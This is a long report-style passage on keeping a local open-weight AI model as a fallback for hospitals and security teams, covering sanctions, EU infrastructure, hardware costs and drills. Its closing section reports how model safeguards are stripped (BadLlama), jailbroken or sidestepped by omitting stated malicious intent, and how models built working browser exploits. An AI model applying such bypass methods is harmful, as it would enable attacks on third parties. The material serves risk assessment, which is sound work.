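In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. It also reported that other suppliers had cut back their work for the court because they feared the US authorities (heise online's *Criminal Court*).

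Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reports that Microsoft stayed in contact with the court while Khan's account was being disconnected. Microsoft also reportedly argued that the court itself had moved his email to Proton (Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*).

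These versions of events may be less contradictory than they sound, because Microsoft could have kept serving the court while one man lost his account. They don't establish who disconnected the account or whether Microsoft insisted on it.

In 2025 the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a European open-source alternative, on about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025). The US government was reportedly considering sanctions against the whole court, which could have affected every American service it used (Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*).

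The case concerns email, but it shows a risk that the Fable 5 suspension did not. Sanctions still apply when the customer changes supplier, so a second American AI provider would probably have to refuse the court too. Few hospitals need to plan for this, but an international court or an aid agency working in a sanctioned country does. For such an organization, a local model would be one of the few dependable sources of AI. The organization would also need its own email and document storage, as the court concluded.

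### What governments are building and buying

The EU's largest project is a set of AI "gigafactories", data centres big enough to train leading models. The European Commission opened bidding for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) gives a headline cost of €30 billion, with about €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors.

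Most of this money is not yet committed. The EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match (Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026)). That would make €2 billion, a fifth of the public share. Most of the rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

The timetable has already slipped. Bids were due on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, extended the deadline for one part of the call to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish approving their contributions, and set 3 December 2026 for the other (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). The original plan was to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites working within 18 months (EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches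 the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026)). An operator choosing a fallback now should therefore not expect to use these sites before the second half of 2028.

When they open, the gigafactories could run models for hospitals and companies as well as train them. This would give Europe more control over the service and perhaps over the model, but not over the chips. Open Future puts the minimum at 600,000 advanced chips, with 75,000 at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of three, and Stan expects them to come from America.

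The Commission also wants to change what public bodies buy. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services into four levels, according to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*. The lowest level would require only that the computers be in the EU, and the highest would require control of the whole supply chain. Evidence from June 2026 suggests that the lowest level would do little to keep an American model running.

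The proposal also includes an "open source first" rule for public purchasing (Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026)). Most open-weight models do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, so a public hospital would have to check whether the final law counts them as open source. The European Parliament and member states still have to agree on the text. The critics who call the proposal discriminatory are mostly non-EU companies, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Another critic, Irion (2026), argues in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that it will probably preserve the status quo.

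Some governments buy European models. The best-known supplier is Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on computers under French control. A hospital could do the same on a smaller scale by downloading one of Mistral's open-weight models. It would then not depend on the United States or China for its data, service or model, but it should still test the model against American and Chinese ones on its own cases.

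### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which is awkward for any government that promotes open weights as a route to independence. In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model trailed the leading hosted model by about three months, and the best American one trailed it by about six.

On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, published the results of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI models (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading site over the preceding year, and the best American open-weight model ranked tenth on the list the committees used,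 behind six Chinese models.

The committees examined three companies:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash, which delivers food, had put 25 families of Chinese models into use, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.
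- Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor programming tool on one from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) compare these models with telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committ­ees' chairs expect AI models to be harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into another product.

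Their own evidence only partly supports the warning that replacing models could take years and cost billions of dollars. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could replace most of the others almost immediately. However, DoorDash knows which models it uses. Cursor's customers didn't, so they couldn't have planned for a replacement. An operator should therefore ask its software suppliers which models their products contain.

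A local fallback is among the easiest uses of a foreign model to reverse, because little daily work depends on it. Replacing the model mainly means repeating the tests, and an operator can do most of that in advance by testing a second model from another country.

The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems, from work under federal contracts (with a narrow waiver process), and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The report also calls for a national effort to build American open-weight models and a standard way to record where a model came from. These are proposals, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the United States had no general ban as of mid-October. Still, an electricity company that keeps a Chinese model for its control room, or a hospital with federal contracts,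 would be sensible to have a tested alternative. Based on the December figures, switching to the best American model would set either one back by about three months of progress.

### Can a downloaded model be turned against its user?

Defenders of Chinese open-weight models can reasonably reply to the comparison with Huawei that weights cannot contact their developer, and that the developer loses control of them once they are public (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Beijing could order Alibaba to stop publishing Qwen, but it could not switch off the copies that Airbnb runs. Even the House committees accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China (Prokerala, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026).

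An operator can address the concerns about data and service by running the downloaded model on a machine kept off the internet, rather than using the Chinese developer's hosted version. However, any faults or slanted answers from training remain in the weights. The operator can reduce that risk with tests and restrictions, whichever country the model comes from.

For a European hospital, running a Chinese model on its own server can be safer for continuity than using a hosted American one, because neither government can turn the Chinese model off. A ban on Chinese models would remove that protection from American operators before they had an equally good domestic model. For that reason, Hsu argues in *China's AI Has Winning Formula* that the United States and its allies should build their own open-weight models instead of banning China's.

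### Whether new open models will keep coming

Operators can keep the models they have already downloaded, but nobody has promised to publish new ones. Future releases depend on the Chinese government, access to chips and what developers gain by giving their work away.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not decided how much openness to allow. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for security and "controllability". The government has the power to stop releases, but Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead it to do so, because China already watches its internet closely and the most capable models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason.

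That reason became stronger soon after he wrote. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone could also use such a model to attack Chinese networks. According to Hsu, Chinese officials have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to some of their most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

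Access to chips also constrains Chinese developers, who had rented data centres abroad to use chips they could not import. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these data centres entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

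For an operator that always uses one developer's latest model, the effect is roughly:

average lag = lag on release day + half the time between releases

Suppose each model is two months behind the best hosted one on release day. If a new model comes out every six months, the average lag is five months. If one comes out every 12 months, the average lag is eight months, and it reaches 14 months just before each new release. The actual lag could be longer, because a developer with fewer chips may also be further behind on release day, or shorter, because another developer may release a model in between.

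Chinese developers have coped with scarce chips before. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) credits their open approach with keeping them close to the leaders despite limited computing power. The House chairs instead attribute much of the progress to distillation, or training on the outputs of American models. If they are right, the safeguards Anthropic added in October against distillation could also slow the next Chinese models.

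The chip shortage also gives developers a reason to keep publishing their models' weights. As Webster notes, a company without enough chips struggles to serve customers while training its next model. Publishing the weights lets others supply the computers to run the model, and the attention it brings helps a start-up attract investors and staff.

That reason may weaken as a developer grows. American companies have earned far more by keeping their models closed, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, and a Chinese developer that caught up might want to do the same. The House committees report that leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such terms are a likely first step for a company that wants more revenue, but they fall well short of ending releases.

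If Chinese releases stopped, operators would still have American and European ones. They would be set back about three months at first. After that, they would depend on whether companies such as Amazon kept publishing models. A complete halt everywhere seems much less likely than a slower supply of weaker models.

### How a fallback ages if releases stop

A stored model doesn't wear out, and working by hand won't become much faster, so the model's advantage over having no model should last.

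An open-weight model's knowledge goes out of date after its training ends. A hospital can largely make up for this by including the current drug list or treatment guideline with each request, and a security team can do the same with notices of newly discovered flaws. This works less well for an attack method that nobody has described yet, where a more capable model might work out what happened from the logs alone.

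The loss is greatest in long, difficult tasks. Mozilla's figures have open-weight models 4.4 months behind, and the length of task that hosted models can manage doubling every 5.5 months. If that pace continued and no new open-weight models appeared for m months, then:

ratio of task lengths = 2^((4.4 + m) / 5.5)

The ratio is 1.74 now, and would be about 8 after one year and 36 after two. This hardly matters for a hospital's discharge letters, since they won't get any longer. A security team would be affected much sooner, because an attacker with a current hosted or stolen model could plan attacks that the team's model could not follow from start to finish. Attackers who rely on open weights would be limited to the same old models as the defenders.

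The software around the model also needs updating, both for security fixes and because a replacement server may not run the old version. Each change means repeating the tests, although a machine with no internet connection can safely go longer between security fixes.

The cheapest precaution is to download models before anyone restricts them. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, so at 8 bits per weight it would take up about 1.1 terabytes and fit on one ordinary drive. An operator could cheaply store one Chinese, one American and one European model, even if it tested only two and had the hardware to run only one at a time.

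## Sizing, paying for and rehearsing the fallback

An operator can store GLM-5.2 on an ordinary drive, but running it requires a server that costs more than $300,000. Much of that cost is fast memory, so the first step is to work out how much memory the chosen model needs.

### How much memory a model needs

The weights alone take up:

memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight / 8

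Z.ai's listing, *GLM-5*, lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion weights. The weights take up 1,488 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 744 at 8 bits and 372 at 4 bits.

The actual 4-bit file is larger, at about 465 gigabytes, because Nvidia's version shrinks only some of the weights. That figure comes from *GLM-5.2* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The guide sets minimums of 1,786, 893 and 558 gigabytes for the three versions, each 20% more than the size of the weights.

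The extra space is for working memory. A model stores some numbers for every token it has read, so this memory grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once. AMD (2026), which makes AI chips, worked out the figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model stores 576 numbers per token in each of 24 layers, at one byte each, so for a text of about a million tokens:

1,048,576 × 576 × 24 = 14.5 gigabytes

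Each of the server's eight chips keeps its own copy, for a total of 116 gigabytes. Ten people with 100,000 tokens each would need about the same amount. An operator short of memory can cap the length of texts or the number of simultaneous requests, but then some staff have to wait.

GLM-5.2 uses only about 40 billion of its weights for each token, which reduces computation but not the memory it needs. Models of this type divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, and the next token may need a different 16, so all 896 have to be in fast memory.

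Featherless, a company that hosts open-weight models, estimates that a server could write at most 11 tokens a second if it kept Kimi K3's experts in ordinary memory instead, because it would have to move about 52 gigabytes for each token at 576 gigabytes a second. That might be fast enough for drafting letters overnight, but it would be far too slow for an agent investigating a break-in.

### Machines and prices

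Nvidia publishes no list prices for these chips, so all the figures here are market estimates or dealers' quotes. The purchase prices come from Pow's *How Much Does Nvidia H200 Cost?* (2026) and IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Prices* (2026). The rental prices also draw on figures from the cloud companies Runpod and CoreWeave.

| Model | Memory for weights | Smallest practical machine | Price to buy | Rent per hour |
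|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 billion weights | 60 GB at 16 bits, 30 at 8, 15 at 4 | One H100 chip (80 GB) | $25,000–31,000, plus a server to hold it | $2–4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 GB at 8 bits | Eight H200 chips (1,128 GB) | $318,000–420,000 | $42–50 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB, mostly at 4 bits | Eight B300 chips (about 2,200 GB) | Over $424,000 | $72–150 |

The last purchase price covers only eight B300 chips, at about $53,000 each. IntuitionLabs also quotes $300,000 to $350,000 for a complete eight-chip server, but marks the figure as unverified. That is less than the chips alone cost, so it is not a reliable figure for budgeting. The alternative for Kimi K3 is two H200 servers, at roughly $740,000.

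By the formula, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take 5,600 gigabytes at 16 bits, 2,800 at 8 and 1,400 at 4. Moonshot trained the model to work at 4 bits and published only that version, with some parts stored at 16. An operator therefore can't save much memory by quantising it further without losing quality. Featherless lists an 861-gigabyte copy that fits on one H200 server, but says it is measurably worse at long chains of reasoning. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X as the easiest set-up. Runpod notes that Moonshot advises at least 64 chips for heavy use, so a single server would suit a small team better than a hospital.

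GLM-5.2 leaves more room to save money. PhalaCloud's *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8* is a 4-bit version that runs on eight older H100 chips, with space for about 400,000 tokens of text. An H100 server costs $250,000 to $320,000, a saving of perhaps $70,000 to $100,000 if this version passes the operator's tests.

A reader of Hugging Face's incident report asked whether a team without such a server could manage with Qwen 3.6 27B, which would fit on a single chip. No one replied with test results. Another reader said that four of Nvidia's small Spark desktop machines can run GLM-5.2, but gave no speed. A small security team could find out whether Qwen is good enough by renting one chip for an afternoon, for a few dollars, and testing the model on its old cases.

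### Reading a log of 17,000 events

A server also has to be fast enough. Lambda, another cloud company, ran GLM-5.2 on eight B200 chips, a newer type than the H200, with 32 requests at once. The server processed 7,270 tokens a second, four-fifths of them input and the rest output.

Hugging Face's log had more than 17,000 events, but the company didn't give its length in tokens. At 500 tokens per event, enough for a command and some of its output, the log would contain 8.5 million tokens:

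8,500,000 / 5,816 = 1,461 seconds, or about 24 minutes

The H200 is slower. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on H200* measured 572 tokens a second per chip for an earlier model in the same series, and eight-ninths of those tokens were text the model read. Eight H200s would read the log in about 35 minutes.

One reading is unlikely to be enough. GLM-5.2 can take in about a million tokens at a time, so the team's software would have to split this log into at least nine parts, and agents would go back to earlier events as they found new clues. Ten readings would take four hours on the B200 server and six on the H200. If the events also averaged 2,000 tokens, because many contained code, ten readings would take 16 hours on the B200 and 23 on the H200. The four- and six-hour estimates fit Hugging Face's statement that its analysis took hours, though the company may have used different hardware.

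Speed matters much less for letters. If each of the hospital's 750 daily requests involved 3,600 tokens, an H200 server could process them all in about ten minutes at full load. The hospital would be paying for a large model's ability, and the server would be idle for most of the day.

### Three ways to keep a model ready

An operator can keep the model running all the time, store the weights and start the model when needed, or keep a server at a separate site. The table compares the costs for GLM-5.2, excluding staff. It spreads the purchase price over three years and assumes 226 hours of use a year, the hospital's estimate of its lost hours. The last column shows how much of 15 three-hour outages each option would cover.

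| Arrangement | Cost per year | Time to start | Hours covered out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own server on site, always running | $106,000, plus power and cooling | Seconds | 45 |
| Rented server, weights already stored there | About $10,000 | About 30 minutes | 37.5 |
| Rented server, weights downloaded each time | About $9,600 | Up to 90 minutes | 22.5 |
| Own server in a separate data centre, always running | $141,000 | Seconds | 45 |

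The start-up times are for Kimi K3, so GLM-5.2, at half the size, should be somewhat quicker. Runpod allows 20 to 60 minutes for the download and another 30 before the model answers. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) reports a faster case, with 32 minutes to download and 11 to start.

Renting is so much cheaper because a fallback is rarely in use. Pow calculates that buying an H200 server pays off only if it is in use about 38% of the time, and 226 hours is under 3% of a year. But a rented server can't replace a local one for in-house data or offline work, and it may not be available when needed. IntuitionLabs notes that some providers had sold out of H100s in February 2026 even though prices had fallen. The cheapest "spot" rentals are a poor choice for emergencies because the cloud company can take the machine back.

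An operator could also buy a server and leave it switched off, or use it for research until it is needed. This saves some electricity but not the purchase price, and it adds start-up time. Reserving a rented server all year is even worse value. At the rate Pow quotes for Amazon's reserved H200 servers, it would cost about $481,000.

A server in the operator's own building can fail in the same event as the systems it backs up, as a basement flood could take out both the hospital's network and its fallback. The H200 server in Pow's example also needs 11 kilowatts reserved for it, and the hospital's generators may already be fully committed to wards and operating theatres. A control room where storms are the main concern might do better with a small model on one H100 card, which draws about 400 watts plus whatever the rest of the machine needs.

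An intruder is harder to plan for than a flood. SANS reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure after the July attack. If the fallback server had been in that third, the team would have had to rebuild it before trusting any of its answers. The fallback therefore needs its own administrator accounts, a network that staff can disconnect from the rest, and a spare offline copy of the weights and software. A separate site also helps, as long as it uses different logins.

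### The decision sum

A local model's value over a year is roughly:

yearly value = H × L × s − C

H is the number of hours lost per year, and L is the cost of each lost hour compared with having the hosted model. The variable s is the share of that loss the local model recovers beyond what the next-best fallback would recover, and C is the yearly cost.

For GLM-5.2 in a separate data centre, C is $141,000 plus a quarter of an engineer's time, or $181,000 if the engineer costs $160,000 a year. For a 30-billion-weight model, the total is about $33,000 a year. That covers a $41,000 chip and basic server spread over three years, about $3,000 a year for hosting, and a tenth of the engineer's time.

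The hospital writes 500 discharge letters a day, and each takes seven minutes longer without a model. At $60 an hour, a day without AI costs $3,500, or about $146 an hour averaged over 24 hours. The security team's figures, which are invented, assume 60 hours a year of serious investigation in which evidence can't leave the building or the team has cut its internet connection, and a cost of $10,000 for each hour of delay.

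| Case | H | L | s | H × L × s | C | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with a second provider, large model | 226 | $146 | 5% | $1,600 | $181,000 | −$179,400 |
| Hospital with no second provider, small model | 226 | $146 | 80% | $26,400 | $33,000 | −$6,600 |
| Security team, large model | 60 | $10,000 | 50% | $300,000 | $181,000 | +$119,000 |
| Security team, small model | 60 | $10,000 | 25% | $150,000 | $33,000 | +$117,000 |

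In the first case, the second provider already recovers 90% of the loss and the local model would recover 95%, so the hospital would pay $181,000 to recover another 5% of the loss. Even if the number of lost hours (H) were ten times higher, that extra recovery would be worth only about $16,000 before costs, which wouldn't justify the purchase.

The hospital's answer changes if it uses the local model every day. It has 50 requests a day that must stay on its own premises, and staff would otherwise handle these by hand. If staff time is worth $1 a minute, the small model would pay for itself by saving a little under two minutes per request, even if the hosted model never failed. This assumes staff do something useful with the time saved. A hospital deciding whether to buy a server should therefore estimate how much it would save on confidential work before considering outages.

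The security team's $119,000 gain is very sensitive to its inputs. Halving any one of H, L or s turns it into a loss of $31,000. The share s is especially uncertain because it depends on what else the team could do. If the team could strip the passwords out of most logs and send those logs to a rented open-weight model, only 20 of the 60 hours might need a local model, and the large server would lose $81,000 a year.

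In this example, the small model recovers only half as much as the large one but does almost as well overall because it costs so much less. A team could start with the small model and buy the large server only if tests on old cases showed a big difference between the two.

The calculation also uses average losses, which can mislead when a loss is rare and large. If a dispute cut the hospital off for 90 days and it had no other fallback, it would lose $315,000 that year. An operator that couldn't absorb that loss might sensibly pay more than the average loss for a fallback, as people do for insurance. An hourly rate also can't measure the harm if a patient's urgent message goes unread. For work like that, the hospital should decide how long it can safely go without help, then choose the cheapest arrangement that starts within that time.

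### What continuity rules ask for

Setting a time limit is already standard practice. In its contingency planning guide, NIST, the US standards institute, asks organisations to work out the maximum tolerable downtime of each system and to plan alternate sites accordingly. Its incident-response guidance, last revised in 2025, recommends learning from exercises, including ones held with suppliers. An older NIST guide describes two main types: tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an emergency, and functional exercises, in which they do their jobs in a simulated one. All of this guidance is voluntary for private companies.

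HIPAA's contingency rule requires US hospitals to have plans for backing up data, restoring it, and protecting patient data while working in emergency mode. Hospitals must also test and revise these plans and rank their systems by importance, unless they document why that would be unreasonable and adopt a suitable alternative. The rule protects patients' records, so it covers a local AI server that stores them but doesn't require a hospital to keep an AI model available. Regulators have postponed stricter rules that would require hospitals to have procedures for restoring their most important systems within 72 hours.

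Hospitals also have downtime procedures for when the patient-record system fails. The US government's SAFER guides, a set of safety checklists for electronic records, recommend keeping enough paper forms on each ward to last at least eight hours and training staff to use them. Medicare requires hospitals to hold two emergency exercises a year. A hospital could add the loss of its AI model to one of these exercises with very little extra work.

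The EU's financial resilience law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, is the most demanding of these. Since January 2025 it has required banks, insurers and other financial companies to test their continuity plans at least once a year, and most must include cyberattacks and a switch to backup systems in those tests. They also need a tested plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. A bank that used a hosted model to screen payments for fraud would probably need such a plan for the model. The law doesn't apply to hospitals, but its requirement to practise the switch is a good one to copy.

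HIPAA's contingency rule and the EU law cover AI systems only as part of the wider technology they regulate, and neither mentions AI. The NIST guidance has no procedure for losing a model either, so an operator has to write its own.

### Running a drill

A tabletop exercise is a cheap way to start, and staff can use an hour to decide who may order the switch, which work moves first, and which work stops. SANS advises naming a human owner for each AI agent and authorising someone in advance to shut it down. The same person, or a deputy on the night shift, could also be authorised to start the fallback.

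A functional drill should then block the hosted model for two or three hours on an ordinary day. Someone records the time until the first usable answer, and staff work through a few old cases with known answers as well as their normal tasks. One group should work without any model. In a hospital, anything that affects patients should keep its normal checks, and the person running the drill must be able to stop it at once. A second drill can also cut the internet connection to reveal parts of the "local" system that still depend on an outside service.

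| Cause of failure | What it looks like in a drill |
|---|---|
| Missing tools or connections | The model answers general questions but can't open the log or the patient's record |
| Prompts tuned to another model | Answers are in the wrong format or leave out required headings, and staff rewrite them |
| Stale versions | The server won't start after an update, or the file differs from the one the team tested |
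| Untrained staff | People look for passwords and instructions while the clock runs |
| Lost manual skill | Staff wait for the model to return instead of starting by hand |

Connections can fail in ways that a quick check misses. One route into Runpod's servers drops any connection after 100 seconds, so testing it with an easy question wouldn't reveal that hard ones fail. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026) warns that the model sometimes issues commands in a format its own software doesn't expect. To an analyst, the model would seem to have decided to search a log and then done nothing.

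Settings can cause as much trouble as prompts. According to vLLM, GLM-5.2 reasons at its highest effort by default. That suits an investigation, but it could make a simple discharge letter take so long that doctors give up on it. The team should write and test separate prompts and settings for the fallback, and store them with the weights.

Model versions become outdated quickly. NVIDIA's published instructions already include performance figures for GLM-5.3. A team with a working copy of GLM-5.2 doesn't have to replace it, but it should set a date to compare the two.

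Training prevents some mistakes that waste a lot of time. Runpod warns that Kimi K3 refuses connections for about half an hour while it loads, with occasional gaps of several minutes in its messages, so it looks frozen. Someone who has never seen this may restart the server and have to wait the half-hour again. The SANS course that DeGrazia teaches on using local models in investigations covers setting them up, building agents and analysing logs with them. A small team needs at least two people who can do all of this, because one of them will sometimes be away.

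The group working without a model shows how long doctors take to write a letter by hand, which the hospital has so far only assumed. If they now need 15 minutes instead of ten, a day without AI costs $6,000 rather than $3,500. The hospital should redo the decision sum with the new figure and give its doctors more practice at writing letters.

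## Estimating the misuse cost of open weights

The hospital's calculation leaves out the harm other people could suffer if a ransomware gang downloads the same weights. Judging a developer's decision to publish a new model requires estimating how much extra harm the release would cause. The evidence supports a rough estimate for cyberattacks, but very little for biological misuse.

### What a developer gives up

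Removing a model's trained refusals is cheap. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) undid the safety training of a 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. A model the size of GLM-5.2 would cost more to alter, but only one person has to do it and share the result.

Running the model costs more than altering it but is still cheap. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and about $85 with the hosted Claude models that these two matched. An attacker can rent the hardware by the hour instead of buying a $300,000 server.

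A developer that releases a model's weights gives up monitoring that can stop real attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The company noticed the activity on its own service, closed the accounts and notified victims.

AISI says that publishing the weights of a highly cyber-capable model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". This is a judgement about control, not an estimate of how much harm will follow.

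### Marginal misuse risk

Marginal misuse risk is the difference between two estimates:

marginal misuse risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

An estimate has to answer four questions:

- *Which attackers?* A state agency with its own experts may gain little from a model that would transform the work of a gang with no one who can write exploits.
- *Compared with which existing tools?* These include ordinary hacking software, older open-weight models, and hosted models whose guardrails the attacker can get past.
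- *Against which defences?* An attack that works on an unwatched test network may fail where someone responds to alarms.
- *Over what time?* If another developer would soon publish a similar model anyway, the release mainly brings the harm forward.

The estimated harm from a release can change a lot depending on what help attackers could get without it. Suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to break into hospitals, and 2% succeed with existing tools but 3% would succeed with a new open-weight model. The release then adds ten break-ins a year. If 40% of the attackers could already get equally good help from a hosted model, it adds six a year. If a similar open-weight model would also have appeared six months later, the release adds three in total.

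*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed a fuller version of this test and concluded that the research of the time was too thin to show how much risk open models added. OpenAI made one of the more serious attempts to measure that risk before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the copy did worse than OpenAI's hosted o3 and was, at most, slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models.

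That comparison depends on what others have already released, which is why Bengio and colleagues worry about a series of small increases. If ten releases each raised the attackers' success rate by a tenth of its previous value, the rate would rise from 2% to 5.2%, though every developer could truthfully say its own model added little. A sensible estimate would therefore also compare the new model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in 2024.

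### What the models refuse

Many attackers won't need to remove any refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the safety organisation SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks, and it refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, a hosted model, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

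CAISI got a more mixed result when it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the trained refusals intact.

| Tester | Requests | What GLM-5.2 refused |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks | None |
| CAISI | 30 security requests with a stated malicious purpose | Most |
| CAISI | 10 exploit-development tasks | None |

The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.2's refusals depend more on stated bad intentions than on whether the work is dangerous. An attacker can leave those intentions unstated. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it did not try to remove the refusals.

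Newer models have not closed this gap. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but a joint government test found a similar weakness in another Chinese model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

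Users can bypass the safeguards on hosted models too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the developers can fix these vulnerabilities for every user. The low refusal rate that worried SaferAI also made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face in July. No test so far has shown that a model can reliably distinguish malicious users from legitimate ones when both send the same material.

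### What the models can do

A model that agrees to help with an attack may not be capable enough to be much use. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on AISI's simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 JavaScript engine, it never built an exploit that gave an attacker full control, while the leading models built an average of 20.

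UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access. This may not apply to real companies, because the simulated network has no defenders and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. But GLM-5.2, released a month before Kimi K3, reached only step 11 on average in the simulation, so a reassuring result can quickly become outdated.

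Epoch AI's Firefox experiment is closer to a real attack, since it used a current browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3 built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. The pages worked against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and the model's fastest attempt took 12 hours.

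The price of about $1,000 per version is for repeating the attack after someone has worked out how to set it up. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work altogether, or roughly $17,000 per version. Some of that went on research a criminal could skip, so a newcomer's first success would probably cost between $1,000 and $100,000. A similar sum spent on Chrome produced no working attack, but Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open-weight models.

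The six successes are also less independent than they look, because attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same unpublished second flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it, which should make future attacks harder. But a model that finds the missing part of an attack itself is more worrying than one that can only work from a published fix.

The experiment gives its strongest evidence of marginal risk on how much time an attacker saves, and its weakest on how much the model adds to existing tools. An attacker previously needed considerable skill or special access to a leading hosted model to exploit fixes so quickly. How much GLM 5.3 adds depends on whether a guarded hosted model would have done the same job for someone who called it a security exercise, as Epoch AI did. Epoch AI paid companies, including Z.ai, to run GLM 5.3, and none blocked the work.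 Those companies could have applied filters and account checks, which would have obstructed Epoch AI at least until it rented its own machine.

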